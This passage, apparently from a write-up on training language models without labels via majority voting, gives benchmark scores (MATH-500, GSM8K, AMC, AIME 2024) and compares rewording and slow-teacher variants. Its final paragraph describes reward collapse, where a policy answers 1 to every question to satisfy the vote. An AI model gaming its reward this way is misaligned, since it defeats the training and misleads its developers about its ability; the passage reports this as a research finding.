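| MATH-500 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| GSM8K | 87.3 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| AMC | 54.2 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 53.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 17.2 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Both versions beat plain voting on three benchmarks and did slightly worse on AIME. The high GSM8K scores are weak evidence of better labels, because the model scored only 27.8% before training and even training on gold labels did worse than plain voting. When Chen and colleagues tested the method with reworded questions, it beat plain voting by 2.1 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but did slightly worse on the other two models.

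Rewording requires a model that can rephrase questions without changing their meaning, and it doubles the number of questions the policy must solve. The slow teacher must instead write its own set of solutions for each vote. Both methods can be used in any subject where answers can be compared, even without a formal checker, but neither removes the incentive behind collapse. A policy that answers 1 to every question will also answer 1 to the reworded versions, and a slow teacher eventually learns to do the same.
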